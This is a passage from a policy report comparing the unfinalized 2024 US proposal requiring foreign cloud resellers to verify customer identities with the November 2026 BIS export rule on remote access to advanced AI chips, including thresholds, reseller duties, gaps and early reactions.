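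The prediction is more believable for resellers of plain virtual servers than for companies that have built their systems around one provider's software. Those companies would find it slow and expensive to leave. A reseller can move much more easily, because a server in Germany or Finland will do the same job. The American provider might then lose the reseller and all the reseller's customers at once, even if none of those customers minded being identified. The prediction about Americans is hard to believe, since most of them would face no more than a check that they were American.

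Foreign customers might be able to avoid the rule without leaving American-owned clouds. The rule would not apply if they bought from a foreign subsidiary with its own data centre. The parent company would keep its revenue, but the customers' identities would go unchecked.

If attackers left as well, abuse of American servers would fall. But American investigators would then need a foreign government's help to get records that they can now subpoena from a US provider, if the provider has them.

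### Allied countries

Two associations that represent foreign industry signed the joint letter: the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association and the Representative of German Industry and Trade. Their signatures show that some businesses in allied countries disliked the proposal, but not that those countries' governments did. The letter never mentions resellers, so it is weak evidence of what Japanese or German resellers thought of their own duties. NSTAC had separately warned that identity checks could cause friction with allies whose help the United States needs against cyber threats.

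The associations asked Commerce to consider limiting the AI-training reports to "countries of concern". This would spare Commerce some paperwork and allies some intrusion, because without the limit a British or Japanese laboratory that rented American servers would have its training runs reported to the US government. But it would not save resellers much work. They would still have to identify their customers and those customers' owners, because a Chinese company could otherwise avoid a report by renting through a front company in Japan or through a reseller there.

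CCIA also warned that other governments might copy the rule and use it against dissidents or journalists, though repressive governments hardly need an American example to do that. A more likely problem is that an allied government could make its own cloud companies impose similar conditions on American resellers, and the US government would find it awkward to object.

### The comparison with banks

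Supporters of the reseller duty can point to banking. A foreign bank that wants to make dollar payments for its customers usually needs an account at a US bank, called a correspondent account. Under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the US bank must monitor that account and assess its risk of money laundering. It cannot serve a shell bank, which has no physical presence anywhere. It must keep a record of someone in the United States who can accept legal papers for the foreign bank. If the foreign bank ignores a US subpoena, the government can order the US bank to close the account within ten business days.

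The resemblance is close in one respect, because in both cases an American company deals with a foreign intermediary and not with the intermediary's customers, and the government gets its leverage by threatening to cut off something valuable. The wording of the proposal's special measures also comes from banking law, with "primary money laundering concern" changed to "primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern".

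But a US bank generally only has to judge whether a foreign bank's controls are good enough for the risk, not identify the foreign bank's customers or guarantee that the foreign bank does so to an American standard. The cloud proposal would have imposed a heavier duty, requiring the provider to "ensure" that its reseller met the American standard. The provider would also have had less help, because foreign banks have licences, supervisors and customer-identification laws at home, whereas a company can often start reselling servers without any of these. The legal basis was also different, since Congress wrote the main banking duties into statute, while Commerce was relying on emergency powers. The coalition noted that neither Commerce nor NSTAC had produced evidence that banking was a useful comparison.

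The subpoena rule is probably the part most worth copying, and the proposal had no direct equivalent. The proposal could have required resellers to name an agent in the United States to accept legal papers, and required providers to drop any reseller that ignored a subpoena. This would have addressed resellers that refuse to answer investigators, but not those that keep no records.

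## What became of the proposal, and what binds foreign cloud firms now?

The 2024 proposal never took effect. BIS accepted comments until the end of April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal since. In December 2024, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still raised the possibility that Commerce would update it before the end of the year. A proposed rule binds nobody, so it does not require foreign resellers to keep an identification program or US providers to make them keep one.

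In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. This rule does not finalize the proposal. It amends the export control regulations, whereas the proposal would have gone into a separate part of Commerce's rules, and it has a different regulatory number (RIN 0694-AK50 instead of 0694-AJ35).

### What the revocation of EO 14110 removed

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked EO 14110, President Biden's order on artificial intelligence. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy.

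Revoking Biden's order removed the clearest authority for the proposal's reseller duties but did not cancel the proposal. IEEPA gives its emergency powers to the President, and Commerce can use only the ones he delegates. Biden's order had delegated the powers to hold providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks and to require reports on AI training. Without it, Commerce has only EO 13984, which Trump signed in 2021 and apparently never revoked. That order depends on the national emergency over cyberattacks, which a president must renew every year. In June 2025, Trump amended the order that declared the emergency but did not end the emergency.

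EO 13984 might give Commerce enough authority to impose a basic duty on resellers. It required Commerce to set standards for verifying the identity of any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". When a provider rents a server to a reseller and the reseller rents it to a user, the user is a sub-lessee in the ordinary sense. If Commerce can make the provider verify that user's identity, it can reasonably let the reseller do it, since only the reseller deals with the user.

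The argument against this is that the order mainly covers foreign persons who obtain accounts from US providers, and a reseller's customer may have no such account. Biden also spelled out the reseller duty in 2023, which suggests that his administration did not think the older order was clear enough. On balance, EO 13984 can probably support a requirement that someone identify sub-lessees. It offers weaker support for the rest of the reseller system, such as the annual forms and the duty to drop a reseller within 30 days. It offers none for the AI-training reports, which it does not mention.

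Trump could remove these doubts with a short new order, so the main obstacle to reviving the proposal is probably political.

### From cloud customers to chips

While the proposal stalled, the government became more concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. BIS had restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. But it had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally use the same chip in a data centre in another country.

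The government tried several responses before November 2026:

- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out worldwide licensing for advanced chips and new controls on the weights of some AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.
- **The May 2025 guidance.** BIS also warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training was mostly outside this warning.
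- **The Remote Access Security Act.** The House of Representatives passed this bill on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled technology through the internet or the cloud.

The bill matters for resellers because BIS could use the new power to require customer checks. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, told companies to expect more customer verification and more paperwork for each transaction. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, also expected the bill to require more know-your-customer checks. The Senate version, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it.

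BIS issued a rule without waiting for Congress. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to act without prior notice and comment. The rule came days after the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed had reportedly bought Nvidia chips in deals worth $12 billion, some of which may have gone to China.

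### The November 2026 remote-access rule

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

The rule does this by regulating the supply of chips to data centres. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds §744.24 to the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These "restricted companies", as this report calls them, have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposal.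 BIS decides each licence application case by case.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

#### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. A data centre crosses the threshold when it provides restricted companies with about 760 H200s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which each have a TPP of roughly 36,000.

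This is a much lower bar than the one in EO 14110. Biden's interim definition of a reportable model specified a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, about 130 times the speed of 760 H200s. Those H200s would need more than four years at full speed to perform the 10^26 operations in the same definition. BIS uses the lower bar because it wants to stop restricted companies from running advanced models as well as training them.

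BIS's explanation is less clear about how to count chips rented to several customers. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Suppose a data centre rents 200 H200s to each of five unrelated Chinese firms. Together the firms have 1,000 chips, which is over the threshold, but none is close to it alone. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests adding them up, and a cautious data centre would do so. If each customer were counted separately, a Chinese company could stay under the threshold by dividing a large order among several subsidiaries or resellers.

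#### Linked data centres and later changes

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips between linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H200s in Japan and another 400 in South Korea, each site is under the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies.

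The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and starts renting them to a Chinese company two years later, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand and played no part in the original export. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Export controls often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

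Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. As the rule is worded, they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Those that continue serving these companies without one "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new chips.

#### Exceptions and extra licences

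The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. The exception could be hard to police, because a cloud company usually can't tell what model a customer is running. A Chinese company could rent chips for a shopping site and use some of them to train a general model.

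The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send these chips to a Malaysian cloud company that serves only Malaysian hospitals, but not to an exempt American competitor in Malaysia.

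### What does the new rule require of resellers?

The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a data centre can't avoid it by selling through a reseller. If a Japanese data centre rents 1,000 H200s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a company in Shanghai, the data centre is giving the Shanghai company indirect access. The chip supplier needs a licence if it knows about this plan when it ships the chips. If the arrangement starts later, the data centre needs one. A second reseller would presumably make no difference, whereas the 2024 proposal was unclear about chains of that length.

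It is less clear whether the Singapore reseller also needs a licence. For later changes of use, BIS puts the duty on the data centre's owner or operator "or other party making the transfer". A reseller that only sells access to someone else's machines does not own or move any chips, but it decides who uses them, and BIS could argue that this makes it a party to the transfer. The argument would be stronger against a reseller that leases whole racks of servers and runs them itself.

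Resellers will probably have to check their customers either way. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers and find out whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. The Japanese data centre can't do this for the Shanghai company unless the reseller tells it who the company is, so it will probably require this in the reseller's contract, much as US providers would have done under the 2024 proposal.

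The checks would be narrower. To apply the licence test, the data centre's operator needs to know where a large user is headquartered, who its ultimate parent is and how much computing power it is getting, but does not need to log every internet address from which each small customer connects.

Export controls also let BIS regulate foreign firms more directly than the proposal would have. They apply to the chips themselves, including many made abroad with American technology, so they can bind a Japanese company that has no American cloud supplier. BIS may struggle to collect a fine in Japan, but it can restrict the company's access to American technology by putting it on the Entity List. A company whose data centre needs new chips every few years has good reason to avoid being listed.

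### How the two rules differ

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | US providers, which had to make their foreign resellers check identities | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, including foreign data centres |
| What triggers the duty? | A customer opening an account | Knowledge that the chips will serve restricted companies above the threshold |
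| Which users matter? | All foreign customers | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Which machines? | Any rented server that a US person owns or that is in the United States | Advanced AI chips, mainly in foreign data centres |
| What is the main harm? | Cyberattacks by people investigators can't identify | Advanced AI that supports foreign militaries and intelligence services |
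| Is it in force? | No | Yes |

The two rules overlap only where a foreign customer rents a large number of AI chips, and even there the new rule seems to leave a gap that the proposal would have covered. The new rule applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A Beijing company could therefore apparently still rent a chip that stays in Virginia, directly or through a foreign reseller, without anyone needing a licence under §744.24. The 2024 proposal would have required the reseller to identify the Beijing company and to report the training of any large model that could aid cyberattacks. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Institute for Security and Technology describes as covering foreign access to computing power in the United States, could close this gap.

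The difference is greatest for ordinary servers. Suppose a small hosting company in Romania rents 50 of them from a US provider and resells them under its own name. One customer pays in cryptocurrency, gives no name and uses a server to attack a hospital in Ohio. The servers contain no advanced AI chips, so the November 2026 rule does not apply, even if the attacker is in China. Adding one H200 would not bring them under the rule, because a single chip is about 0.13 percent of the threshold.

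If the Romanian company kept no records, investigators may never learn who the customer was. The 2024 proposal was meant for this case, since it would have made the company identify the customer before opening the account. Under the new rule, investigators have no more leads than they had in 2021.

### Early reactions

Supporters of the November rule have focused on China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step" in a statement the committee published as *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Chinese government called the rule "economic coercion", according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

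Chan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect plans for data centres abroad.

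Smaller Chinese developers may be less able to adjust. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas capacity could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

Two of Reuters' unnamed sources said Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. But Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, and the same BIS rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. That makes it hard to tell how much of the disruption comes from the limits on renting. Lau expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic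 chips in the long run, which would leave foreign cloud companies with fewer Chinese customers and the United States with less influence over them.

American lawyers have focused more on how the rule will work. Morrison Foerster advised companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity across sites. It also suggested that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to restricted companies from the rest. The firm called some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". This matters to data centres that served Chinese customers when BIS's published position was that cloud access was not an export.

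Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had not decided by early December how much spending to move. According to AsiaOne, they were waiting to see how aggressively Washington would enforce the rule.
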